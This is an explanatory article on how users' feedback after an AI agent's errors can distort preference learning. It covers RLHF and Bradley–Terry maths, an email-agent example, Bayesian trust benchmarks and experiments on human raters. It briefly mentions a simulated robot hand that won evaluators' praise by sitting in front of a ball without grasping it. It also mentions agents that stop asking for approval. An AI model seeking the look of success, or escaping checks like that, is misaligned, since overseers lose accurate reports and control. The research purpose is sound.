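# How user reactions to an AI agent's mistakes distort the preferences it learns

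## What post-error feedback is and how it enters preference data

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their judgements, such as which of two answers they prefer, how they rate a piece of work, and what they correct, approve or refuse. Developers use it to train chatbots, recommender systems, robots and AI agents, which are programs that act on a person's behalf by sending messages, editing files or running commands.

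Learning preferences from feedback works to the extent that people's judgements reflect what they want, and an agent's mistake can make those judgements less reliable. A user whose agent has deleted the wrong folder may start refusing actions they welcomed the day before, rate ordinary work lower, or write a rule against a whole class of actions. Some of this strictness reflects a lesson about the agent that the user will continue to endorse, but some may fade within a week. A learning system receives the same refusals in both cases, so it may mistake a temporary reaction for a lasting preference or discard a warning it needed.

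### How a system learns from feedback

The best-known version of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward inferred from people's judgements. Its modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots to do things, such as a backflip, that people can easily recognise but struggle to define in code. People compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network used their answers to estimate a reward function, a numerical description of how good outcomes are for a person, and the robot learned through practice to raise the estimated reward. Learning the backflip took about an hour of human feedback.

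Language models are trained in much the same way, with text in place of video. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. One example pair answers the question of who is president of South Africa. The first answer gives only the name Jacob Zuma, while the second names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which might be accuracy, caution or length, so the reward model has to separate these possible reasons using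 many pairs.

The link between reward and choice is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a short draft has a reward of 2 for a user and a long draft has a reward of 1. The user then picks the short one with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73 percent. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. To learn the rewards, the system searches for the values that make the user's recorded choices most probable. If a user picks the short draft 73 times in 100, the system infers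 a reward gap of about 1.

### Forms of feedback

People rarely give a working agent clear-cut comparisons. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) divides feedback into instructive (what to do) and evaluative (how well the agent is doing), and an agent's user regularly gives both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes interfaces in which the user approves, rejects or modifies a proposed action, leaves a standing instruction to always ask before a certain step, or edits the agent's output, in which case the difference between the two versions becomes a training signal.

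Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to treat nearly all such behaviour as a comparison. They model each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, including options nobody listed, and map each option to a course of events that can be assigned a reward. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so switching it off counts as preferring that the robot stand still rather than carry on. The table applies this idea to feedback from an agent's user.

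| Feedback | What the user chose between | What the system infers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Draft A and draft B | The chosen draft has the higher reward |
| Rating, praise or blame | A good mark and a bad one | A bad mark means the work fell short of what the user expected |
| Correction | The edits the user could have made | The edited version has the higher reward |
| Approval or refusal | Letting an action go ahead and blocking it | A refusal means that not acting has the higher reward |
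| Stopping the agent | Letting it carry on and halting it | Halting beats whatever the agent was about to do |

Errors can affect later feedback through this scheme. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations, so a mistake that changes those expectations can change the feedback for work of the same quality. They also say that a robot switched off in a panic should infer that its next move had "a tragically low reward". That inference is sensible when the panic is well founded, but a user who has just watched something go wrong may also stop a harmless action, and the agent would then wrongly infer that the action was bad. Users' choices may also depend on their capability beliefs, meaning what they think the agent can reliably do, as Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of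 Human Beliefs in RLHF*.

### The assumption of a stable reward plus noise

A person shown the same pair twice will sometimes answer differently. The usual explanation is that the person has one fixed reward function and random noise affects the answers. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain that if every label is a noisy sample of one stable preference probability, then enough labels will recover that probability. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. In the example of the two drafts, this lowers the probability from 73 percent to about 71, which weakens the preference but doesn't reverse it.

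Lindner and El-Assady object that most methods assume people are noisy but unbiased and don't change during the interaction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls the assumption of static preferences unrealistic and adds that AI systems can change what people want.

People's answers to the same question can change even when no AI agent has made a mistake. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and repeated six of the cases throughout. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often when the case was hard. Models trained on the least stable participants' answers predicted them less accurately, by 5 to 16 percentage points depending on the type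 of model. Researchers need a baseline like this before attributing a change in feedback to an agent's error, because some of the change would have happened anyway.

### The email example

In a hypothetical example, an agent writes emails and asks the user's permission before sending them. The user approves 21 of its first 30 requests. The agent then sends a confidential message to the wrong person, and the user approves one of its next 10 comparable requests. What long-run approval rate should the agent now expect from the user?

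*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that agents learn from a user's behaviour which actions need approval. If the user always approves web searches, for example, the agent stops asking about them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes small models that learn a pattern from a user's past approvals and denials, apply it to similar actions, and can let it decay over time.

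The user's angry note about the misdirected message is feedback on the error because it judges the mistaken action itself, and the agent should clearly learn from it. The nine refusals are post-error feedback, which concerns behaviour other than the mistake. If the agent had not made the mistake, the user would probably have approved about seven of those ten requests. The two kinds of feedback can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a user who refuses may be objecting to one message or to letting an agent send mail at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems let users tell the agent which of these they mean.

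The drop is unlikely to be chance. If the user still approved each request independently with probability 0.7, one approval or none in ten would occur about once in 7,000 tries. Something has changed, but the count doesn't show what. It may be a transient reaction, which follows an error and fades without any lasting change in what the user wants. The user may also have realized that they had never wanted software to have access to confidential mail, or may have come to care more about privacy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates learning about one's own desires from a genuine change of values, and argues that standard methods adapt much more easily to the former. Keswani and colleagues concluded that, even with repeated sessions, choices alone seldom showed why a given person had changed.

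The approvals from before the error are also shaky evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of that coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but the company also takes the figure as a sign that review can become a habit. Salerno and colleagues likewise warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. If the email user had been clicking through without reading, the error may have made them start paying attention, and the ten answers after it would then be better evidence of their wishes than the thirty before it. The approval rate is 55 percent across all 40 requests and 10 percent across the last ten, and so far there is no reason to trust either figure.

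### Why a systematic shift is worse than noise

Random noise in preference labels averages out as data accumulates, but a consistent push in one direction does not. If raters are indifferent between two styles of answer, the true share for each is 50 percent. With 100 labels, the observed share typically misses by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 by half a point. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's worked cases, a fifth of the labels come from raters in an altered state that makes them 15 points more likely to choose one style. The observed share then settles at 53 percent, and more labels only reduce the uncertainty around that figure.

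Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raising the preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53 adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. This is a small change for a single pair, but the last stage of RLHF can amplify it. That stage multiplies the odds of the favoured style by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

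These numbers are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer their account of annotators under sustained strain as a hypothesis to test. The same arithmetic applies to users who have just seen a mistake, as long as the share of affected labels stays up as the data grows. Ten unusual answers after a single error would have little effect among a year of ordinary ones. Recurring errors keep the share up. The share also stays up if the agent stops asking once the user has refused often enough, because it then never receives the approvals that would have corrected it.

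How quickly user reactions enter training also matters. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns live users' reactions into rewards and can ship a new version of its Composer model every five hours. At that pace, users' irritation at a bad release could shape the next one before they calm down. Jackson and colleagues report no such case, and Cursor tests each version before release. Cursor also trains its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, on the suggestions users accept and reject.

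In experiments reported in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), systematic shifts in graded ratings did little harm to the reward models trained on them, while random labels made the models less accurate. Average accuracy on one benchmark fell from 0.804 with a quarter of the labels randomised to 0.532, close to guessing, with all of them randomised. By contrast, simulations in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found that raters who consistently scored too high or too low, and especially raters who squeezed their scores into a narrow range, did more damage than raters who added random error.

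The results probably differ because the models had to predict different things. If a user takes one star off every draft, the ranking stays the same, so a model that needs only the ranking is unaffected, while a model that must predict the star ratings makes errors. Approvals seem vulnerable to the same problem as star ratings. When a user becomes less willing to approve sending email, leaving the message unsent does not become less appealing too, so the reward gap between the two options changes. Taken at face value, the approval rates in the email example imply that the reward for sending minus the reward for not sending fell from about +0.85 to −2.2.

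### Four links from an error to a worse agent

The full case that post-error feedback distorts learning has four links, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Errors change later feedback: after a mistake, users judge comparable work differently than they would have without it.
2. The change exceeds what the error justifies, given what the user knew before and what another mistake would cost. Such a reaction is an overcorrection.
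3. The change fades, while what the user wants stays the same.
4. Training on the feedback makes the agent's later behaviour worse for the user.

Much of the research tests a single link, and a result on one is weak evidence about the others. If a user's approvals fall steeply and never recover, the user may have correctly judged the agent unreliable, and the agent should then learn from the fall. Harm can also occur when the user doesn't overcorrect. For example, a user may reasonably refuse every message until the developer has repaired the address book, but an agent that learned those refusals as a permanent preference would still hold back mail long after the repair.

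## Formal models: why one refusal has several explanations

In the email example, the user's approval rate fell from 70 percent to 10 percent after the agent misdirected a confidential message. At least three explanations fit the drop:

- The user now thinks the agent is less capable. They want the same things as before but expect more mistakes.
- The user is angry at the agent or wants to punish it, and will calm down.
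- The error taught the user something lasting about their own priorities, for example that confidentiality matters more to them than speed.

How the agent should respond to a refusal depends on its cause. If the user now thinks the agent is less capable, it should hold back until it is more reliable and then expect approvals to return. If the user is angry, the agent's earlier estimate of their wishes is still correct. The agent should permanently revise the reward function only if the user's priorities have changed.

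Each of the three explanations can account for the same drop in approvals. Suppose a message is worth 1 to the user if it reaches the right person, −9 if it reaches the wrong one, and 0 if it isn't sent. If the user believes the agent gets the address right 95 percent of the time, sending is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average. Suppose too that the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with values multiplied by 1.7 so that an average value of 0.5 produces the original 70 percent approval rate. For the rate to drop to 10 percent, the value of approving has to fall to about −1.3. That would happen if the believed accuracy fell from 95 to 77 percent, if anger made approving feel worse by 1.8, or if the value of a misdirected message fell from −9 to −45.

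| What changed | Approval of the usual emails | Approval of emails where a mistake costs only 1 | Approval of the usual emails when a human assistant with 95 percent accuracy sends them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed accuracy fell to 77 percent | 10% | 71% | 70% |
| Anger at the agent makes approving worse by 1.8 | 10% | 18% | 70% |
| A misdirected confidential message now costs 45 | 10% | 82% | 10% |

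The agent can't tell which explanation is right from the user's response to the usual emails, but other requests might help. The angry user won't let the agent send even harmless messages, while the user with new priorities wouldn't let a human assistant send confidential ones either. This assumes that the anger is aimed only at the agent, since a user who is angry with everyone who handles their mail would refuse the human assistant too.

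### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

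More data doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. In these terms, anger and mistaken beliefs about the agent's capabilities are part of the planner, new priorities are part of the reward, and refusals show only the combined effect of the two.

Preferring simpler explanations gives hardly any reason to think that the user dislikes leaks rather than loves them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together, and they find that some absurd explanations are very short. In one, the person has no desires and the planner just lists their behaviour. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do, so the email user would value each refusal for its own sake. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of almost the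 same length, in which the person wants the opposite and is as bad as possible at getting it.

Their further claim, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, is less secure. They call it a conjecture and support it mainly by the amount of detail needed to describe human biases. But human behaviour is complicated too, and a complicated explanation may still be the shortest way to produce it. A similar argument would also cast doubt on using simplicity to find the laws of physics, which seems to work. The objection does not apply to the mirror-image explanation, since reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little to a program.

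Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show how opposite motives can lead to the same action. Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example closer to an agent's error, in which a machine changes a person's behaviour, for instance through manipulative advertising. An observer can say that the person now rationally pursues a new reward, or that the reward is the same and something has overridden the person's planning. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. For manipulation, Armstrong and Mindermann favour the second because a genuine switch to the new reward seems very unlikely beforehand. Anger after an error can be explained in the same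 two ways, but assuming that the reward is unchanged is riskier there, since people do sometimes learn from a mistake what they care about.

People make such judgements about each other all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which desires are likely and what behaviour is reasonable. A preference-learning system also needs assumptions, such as that anger fades and priorities last. Some statistical models express this with a term that decays over time.

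### A preference model that includes beliefs about the agent

Dandekar and colleagues supply an assumption about the first explanation: when people compare two courses of action, they consider what the agent is likely to do next. Their belief-based model competes with two older ones, and all three put a score S into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(S(A) − S(B))))

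A and B are trajectories, or step-by-step records of an agent's behaviour, and α sets how reliably the person chooses the one with the higher score S. The models differ only in how they calculate S. Each multiplies a quantity at every step t by γ^t and adds up the results, where γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight.

| Model | Score S | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ γ^t r_t | The rewards collected during the trajectory |
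| Regret | Σ γ^t A\*(s_t, a_t) | The quality of each action if the agent behaves perfectly afterwards |
| Belief-based | Σ γ^t A^belief(s_t, a_t) | The quality of each action if the agent then behaves as the person expects |

In the scores, A stands for advantage, which is the value of taking action a in situation s minus the value of behaving as usual there: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Both values include future rewards, so they depend on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The regret model uses the best possible policy, while the belief-based model uses the policy the person imagines the agent will follow.

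Christiano and colleagues used the partial-return model, which *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) calls the most common. It leaves out everything outside the clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives the example of two short paths in a task where each step subtracts 1 point. Both paths have a return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts no preference between them, even if one path consists of better moves. The regret model predicts a preference for the better moves. It also fitted people's choices better in the tests reported in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022).

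But the regret model assumes a perfect agent. Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road far from it. A labeller who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, because a perfect driver would waste time on the longer one. If the trained car then drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge, and a preference for the longer road would have produced a better driver.

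The model offers a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky action, after which the agent either wins or loses the same amount. A labeller who expects the agent to win more than half the time should prefer the risky action. If that labeller sees the agent make a mistake and lowers their estimate of its chance of winning from 80 to 40 percent, their preference flips even though their reward function has not changed. A system that assumes partial return would have to explain the new label by a change in reward. The driving-video study supports the premise that people's beliefs about an agent's capability affect their choices.

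A lower opinion of the agent doesn't always make feedback harsher. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. Participants first watched two rounds of bad, acceptable or good behaviour, and then everyone saw the same acceptable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated its first step an average of +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after acceptable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people judge an action against the agent's current policy, which amounts to using that policy in the advantage formula. After an error, a user could therefore rate ordinary work higher, because it now looks like an improvement, but be less willing to approve a risky action.

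A system with an accurate model of the user's beliefs can sometimes infer what the user wants from their feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat feedback as a judgement of what the person thinks happened. They cite a simulated robot hand that evaluators praised for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that accounted for this mistake could interpret the praise as approval of grasping.

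For the email user who thinks that 23 percent of messages go astray, the refusals imply that 0.77 times the value of a correct delivery plus 0.23 times the value of a leak is about −1.3. Values of 1 and −9 fit, but so do −1.3 and −1.3, which describe someone who dislikes every email the agent sends. The user's answer about a message they consider 99 percent safe would distinguish the two pairs, because its value would be +0.9 under the first and −1.3 under the second. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs vary enough from case to case to cover every possible combination of the features they care about. A user who regards every email as equally risky after an error doesn't provide that variation. In practice, the system would also have to estimate the user's beliefs.

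### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues also ask which belief a labeller ought to hold. They consider a belief ideal if it leads to labels that teach the agent the best policy it can learn from a fixed set of comparisons. The ideal belief can differ from an accurate view of the agent today. For example, if training will remove the weakness behind an error, a labeller who assumes the weakness is permanent will be too cautious.

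Let δ be the difference between the ideal belief and the labeller's belief about the value Q of one action in one situation. With J for a policy's expected total reward, discounted by γ, their main theorem states that

J(policy from the labeller's belief) ≥ J(policy from the ideal belief) − δ / (1 − γ)

The theorem assumes that each trajectory shows a single step, that the labeller misjudges only one action, and that the labels contain no noise. It also assumes that the agent stores a separate choice for every situation and always obeys the labels. Under these conditions the trained agent takes whichever action the labeller values most, so a misjudgement does harm only if it makes a worse action look best. That action can be worse by at most δ, since the misjudgement is too small to hide a larger gap. The agent therefore loses at most δ each time it meets the situation. Even if this happens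 at every step, the discounted losses δ + γδ + γ²δ + … add up to at most δ / (1 − γ). With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 5.

A tighter version multiplies this loss by the discounted share of time the agent spends in the situation. If that share is 10 percent, the limit in the example falls from 5 to 0.5. Excessive caution about a rare action therefore does little harm, but an email agent that wrongly learns not to send email loses most of its usefulness.

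The proof has a gap because it assumes that the ideal belief assigns accurate values to both actions, while the definition requires only that the belief lead to the best policy. In the win-or-lose example, suppose the trained agent would always win. Believing that it wins 51 percent of the time produces the right label and so counts as ideal, but a slightly lower estimate of 49 percent reverses the label and loses the entire gain. The bound is guaranteed only if the ideal belief is also accurate about the sizes of the gains and losses.

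Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to noisy labels, where a misjudgement makes the worse action more likely instead of certain. If the ideal policy takes that action 10 percent of the time and α × δ = 1, the share rises to 23 percent. They offer this version as a qualitative guide. Neither version covers agents built on neural networks, where a label about one situation can change behaviour in others.

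One experiment tested how a simulated labeller's wrong beliefs affect an agent that crosses a grid of 49 cells. The agent earns 200 points for reaching the goal and loses 200 for entering either of two cliff cells, and it sometimes makes a random move. The labeller compares 100 recorded trajectories, assuming a rate of random moves that may be wrong. The table gives the average return after training, with the assumed rate in the rows and the actual rate in the columns.

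| Assumed rate | Actual rate 0.0 | Actual rate 0.1 | Actual rate 0.3 | Actual rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Assuming the correct rate of random moves gives the best result in three of the four columns, though its lead is small when the actual rate is 0.3. When the actual rate is 0.1, a labeller who assumes a perfect agent does better than one who assumes the correct rate (3.11 against 1.47). Assumptions further from the actual rate don't always give worse results. When the agent makes no random moves, assuming a rate of 0.5 gives a better result than assuming 0.3. When the actual rate is 0.5, assuming 0.1 gives the worst result in the column, lower than assuming a perfect agent.

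The table supports the claim that wrong beliefs about an agent's capability can damage training, but not that the damage grows steadily with the error. Here, underestimating the agent also did more damage than overestimating it. Assuming a rate of 0.5 for a perfect agent lost 4.45 points, while assuming perfection for an agent with a rate of 0.5 lost 1.09. These results concern the fourth link in the chain from error to worse agent, and they come from simulated labellers whose beliefs the experimenters set.

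### A benchmark for overcorrection

The second link concerns whether the user's belief about the agent's capability falls by a reasonable amount after an error or by too much. Judging this requires a standard for how far the belief should move. Bayes' rule provides one when the user's earlier belief and the costs are known.

As in the email example, a correct action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9. If p is the chance that the agent succeeds, the expected value of approving is p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9, so a user who maximises expected value approves when p is at least 0.9. Suppose the user's belief about the agent's success rate is a Beta(19,1) distribution, which carries roughly the weight of 19 successes and 1 failure. Its mean is 19/20, or 0.95. Each new success adds 1 to the first number, and each new failure adds 1 to the second.

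| What the user has seen | Belief | Chance of success | Value of approving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error yet | Beta(19,1) | 0.950 | +0.50 | Approve |
| One failure | Beta(19,2) | 0.905 | +0.05 | Approve |
| Two failures | Beta(19,3) | 0.864 | −0.36 | Refuse |
| Two failures, then seven successes | Beta(26,3) | 0.897 | −0.03 | Refuse |
| Two failures, then eight successes | Beta(27,3) | 0.900 | 0.00 | Approve |

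By this standard, a user who begins refusing after one failure has overcorrected slightly and loses an expected 0.05 per request. After two failures, refusal is correct until the user has seen eight successes, because the threshold of 0.9 requires nine successes for every failure, counting those in the starting belief. A fall to the 77 percent that could explain the email refusals would be a clear overcorrection after one error, since this user should need five failures to become that pessimistic.

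Whether refusing is excessive depends on how much experience lies behind the user's starting belief. A user with a Beta(190,10) belief also expects 95 percent success but should keep approving through 11 failures. A user with a Beta(9.5,0.5) belief expects 95 percent too, but a single failure lowers that to 86.4 percent, so this user should refuse immediately. The answer also depends on the loss from a leak. If the user has correctly learned from the error that this loss is 45, approval requires a success chance of about 98 percent, and refusing is correct even at the original 95 percent. An observer who sees only the refusals can't tell whether they are excessive.

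Trust researchers have used the same distribution to describe how people actually react. The model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) gives successes and failures separate weights, both of which the benchmark sets to 1. A person who counts each failure twice would lower their estimate from 0.95 to 0.864 after one mistake, while the benchmark would take two mistakes to fall that far. In an experiment with a robot that moved tiles, *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) estimated weights of 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure, a ratio of about 1.2. This ratio suggests that people react more strongly to failure, but it doesn't prove that they overcorrect, because a failure may be better evidence than a success of how the robot will perform next.

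Describing an agent's reliability with one number is also a simplification. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) points out that an incorrect explanation, a forgotten preference and a failed manoeuvre affect different expectations about a driving agent. Similarly, a misdirected email is evidence about how an agent handles addresses, but it is weak evidence about how it searches the web. A user who also starts refusing searches may be overcorrecting, even if their new caution about email is exactly right.

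Someone can react to an error in the right direction and still be too strict. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 simulated collaborations with stated rules and costs, so that they could calculate the best action at every point. They tested language models, not people, in the role of the partner who decides how far to rely on the other. In one case, the best choice was a basic contract after the other partner succeeded and a performance contract after a failure. Two of the seven models instead chose the performance contract after success and a costlier guaranteed contract after failure. They correctly became more cautious after the failure but bought too much protection in both cases, which researchers would have missed if they had measured only the change.

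### How refusal stops the evidence

Eight successes restore approval in the benchmark only if the user sees them. A user who refuses every request after two failures sees none, so their estimate of the agent's success rate stays at 0.864 however reliable the agent is. Under that Beta(19,3) belief, there is a 35 percent chance that the true success rate is above 0.9. If it is, the user keeps refusing an agent they would approve if they knew its true success rate. If the agent also stops asking, neither the user nor the agent gets the evidence that would correct the error.

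Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this pattern the hot stove effect. People avoid options that have turned out badly, so they rarely discover that they have underestimated one. If they overestimate an option, they keep choosing it and learn that it is worse than they thought.

A learner can underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) gives an example in which a learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. The option's true average is 0. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after ten more trials, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after one more. If results have a standard deviation of 1, the final averages of many learners have a mean of −0.14, and about 59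 percent of them are below zero.

Updating by Bayes' rule removes the bias on average but not for the typical person. Denrell proves that when beliefs and results follow normal distributions and people sample more after good results, most Bayesian learners end up with an estimate below the starting average. A minority with high estimates offsets them. Most users could therefore underrate an agent even if they all reasoned correctly from what they saw.

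Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the effect, but also makes the learner stay longer with options that really are bad. A user who keeps approving after two failures to learn more accepts an expected loss of 0.36 on the next observation. Checking the agent's work before it takes effect reduces that loss when the user can recognise a mistake in time. If the agent shows each email with its recipient before sending, the user can get the missing evidence from eight correctly addressed drafts without risking another leak.

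## Experiments on people giving feedback: what seeing an error changes

The formal models describe ways a mistake could change a user's later feedback. To test whether it does, researchers would need to show an agent's mistake to some people but not others, then ask both groups to judge the same work, which doesn't contain the mistake. If the people who saw the mistake judge more strictly, it has affected their later feedback. Most experiments on how people teach robots and software agents lack part of this design. Some record only what people think of the mistake itself, and others change people's beliefs without showing them a mistake.

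### A crash followed by ordinary driving

Dandekar and colleagues came closest to the full design, using videos of a simulated self-driving car. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One watched the car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, understanding that their answers would help improve the car.

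Both clips in each pair showed legal driving on the same road for the same length of time, but in one clip the car saved time with a manoeuvre that could end badly if done imperfectly. In one pair, for example, the car either stayed behind a slow driver or overtook and got further across a bridge.

People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe drive. A gap this large would be unlikely if the videos made no difference (p = 0.015). Dandekar and colleagues describe the effect as small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen crash viewer would favour the cautious clips more than a randomly chosen safe-drive viewer about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

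The evidence about the crash itself is weaker. Neither the crash group (p = 0.229) nor the safe group (p = 0.847) differed significantly from the group that saw no video, so the safe drive may have caused part of the gap between the two video groups by making people bolder. The study was also too small to settle this. If the crash accounted for half the gap, comparing two groups of 46 people would detect its effect about one time in four at best. The group without a video is also an imperfect baseline, because only the other two groups had to write down which skills the car should learn.

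Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people but analysed 138, or 46 per group. They removed 113 who failed attention checks, then dropped eight more at random to make the groups equal. They used only answers given with extremely high confidence, because in their experience low confidence in online surveys often means the person has stopped paying attention. But participants reported their confidence after watching the video, so if the crash made some people less sure about the close calls, this filter removed more of those answers from one group than from another. They report no analysis of the full set of answers.

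They also checked whether the videos changed participants' beliefs about the car's skills. GPT-4 scored each participant's written description of those skills for safety from 1 to 10, and the scores were lower after the crash. This fits the belief-based model, but the crash may also have made accidents in general easier to imagine, and so made people want more caution from any driver. Asking the same participants to judge clips of a human driver would help separate the two explanations.

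The study supports the first step from an error to a worse agent, though it mainly compared the crash with a good drive. It provides little evidence about overcorrection, because someone who has just watched the car crash has good reason to prefer that it stay behind the slow driver. The participants also had no earlier experience of this car, so one failure could reasonably change their opinion of it a lot.

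### Changing beliefs without an error

An error can also change what users believe about the agent's environment. After the misdirected email, the user might conclude that the address book is full of outdated entries, which would make email risky no matter who sent it. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested whether such beliefs affect feedback.

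The 211 participants helped a character called Elfie plan routes to a cookie across a grid with holes in it. A short route ran along the edges of the holes and a longer one kept away from them. The goal was the same for everyone, but some participants read that the ground was stable and Elfie would not slip, while the others read that it was extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so no success or failure could change their minds.

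Each participant gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that stopped Elfie and forced a new route. Shaheen and colleagues scored each response by how close it came to the best routes for slippery ground and for stable ground. They also asked how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes, which let them estimate how much of the text's effect came from changing that belief. The table shows how many standard deviations feedback shifted after the reassuring text compared with the warning. Negative numbers mean a shift towards the shorter, riskier routes.

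| Effect of the reassuring text | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| Through the rated chance of slipping | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| By other routes | −0.475 | −0.662 |
| Sum | −1.07 | −0.99 |

The 95 percent intervals for the effects through belief are −0.920 to −0.292 and −0.547 to −0.149, and both exclude zero. The total shift is large, at about one standard deviation. A learning system built on the assumption that everyone knew the ground was stable would infer that the people who read the warning enjoyed long walks.

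About two thirds of the effect on the icy maps, and nearly half on the grassy ones, was not explained by participants' ratings of the chance of slipping. A single five-point rating may be too crude to capture the whole belief. Some participants may also have responded as they thought the text implied they should, although Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without giving advice about routes. The split between the two rows is less certain than the totals because the researchers randomised the text but not the belief.

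The experiment showed no sign that the effect differed between choosing, correcting and stopping. This suggests that replacing an agent's approval prompts with an edit button would not remove the influence of a mistaken belief. But the beliefs in this experiment came from a few lines of text. Seeing a real error might change people's beliefs less than reading an explicit statement that the ground is dangerous, or it might change them more, because an error is direct evidence and can be upsetting.

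### How people respond to the error itself

In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024), participants watched six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. In two videos, the robot added lettuce or tomatoes correctly. In the other four, it poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the tomatoes, spilled the onions or added dishwasher pods. After each video, participants gave feedback to help the robot improve and marked the part of the video the feedback was about.

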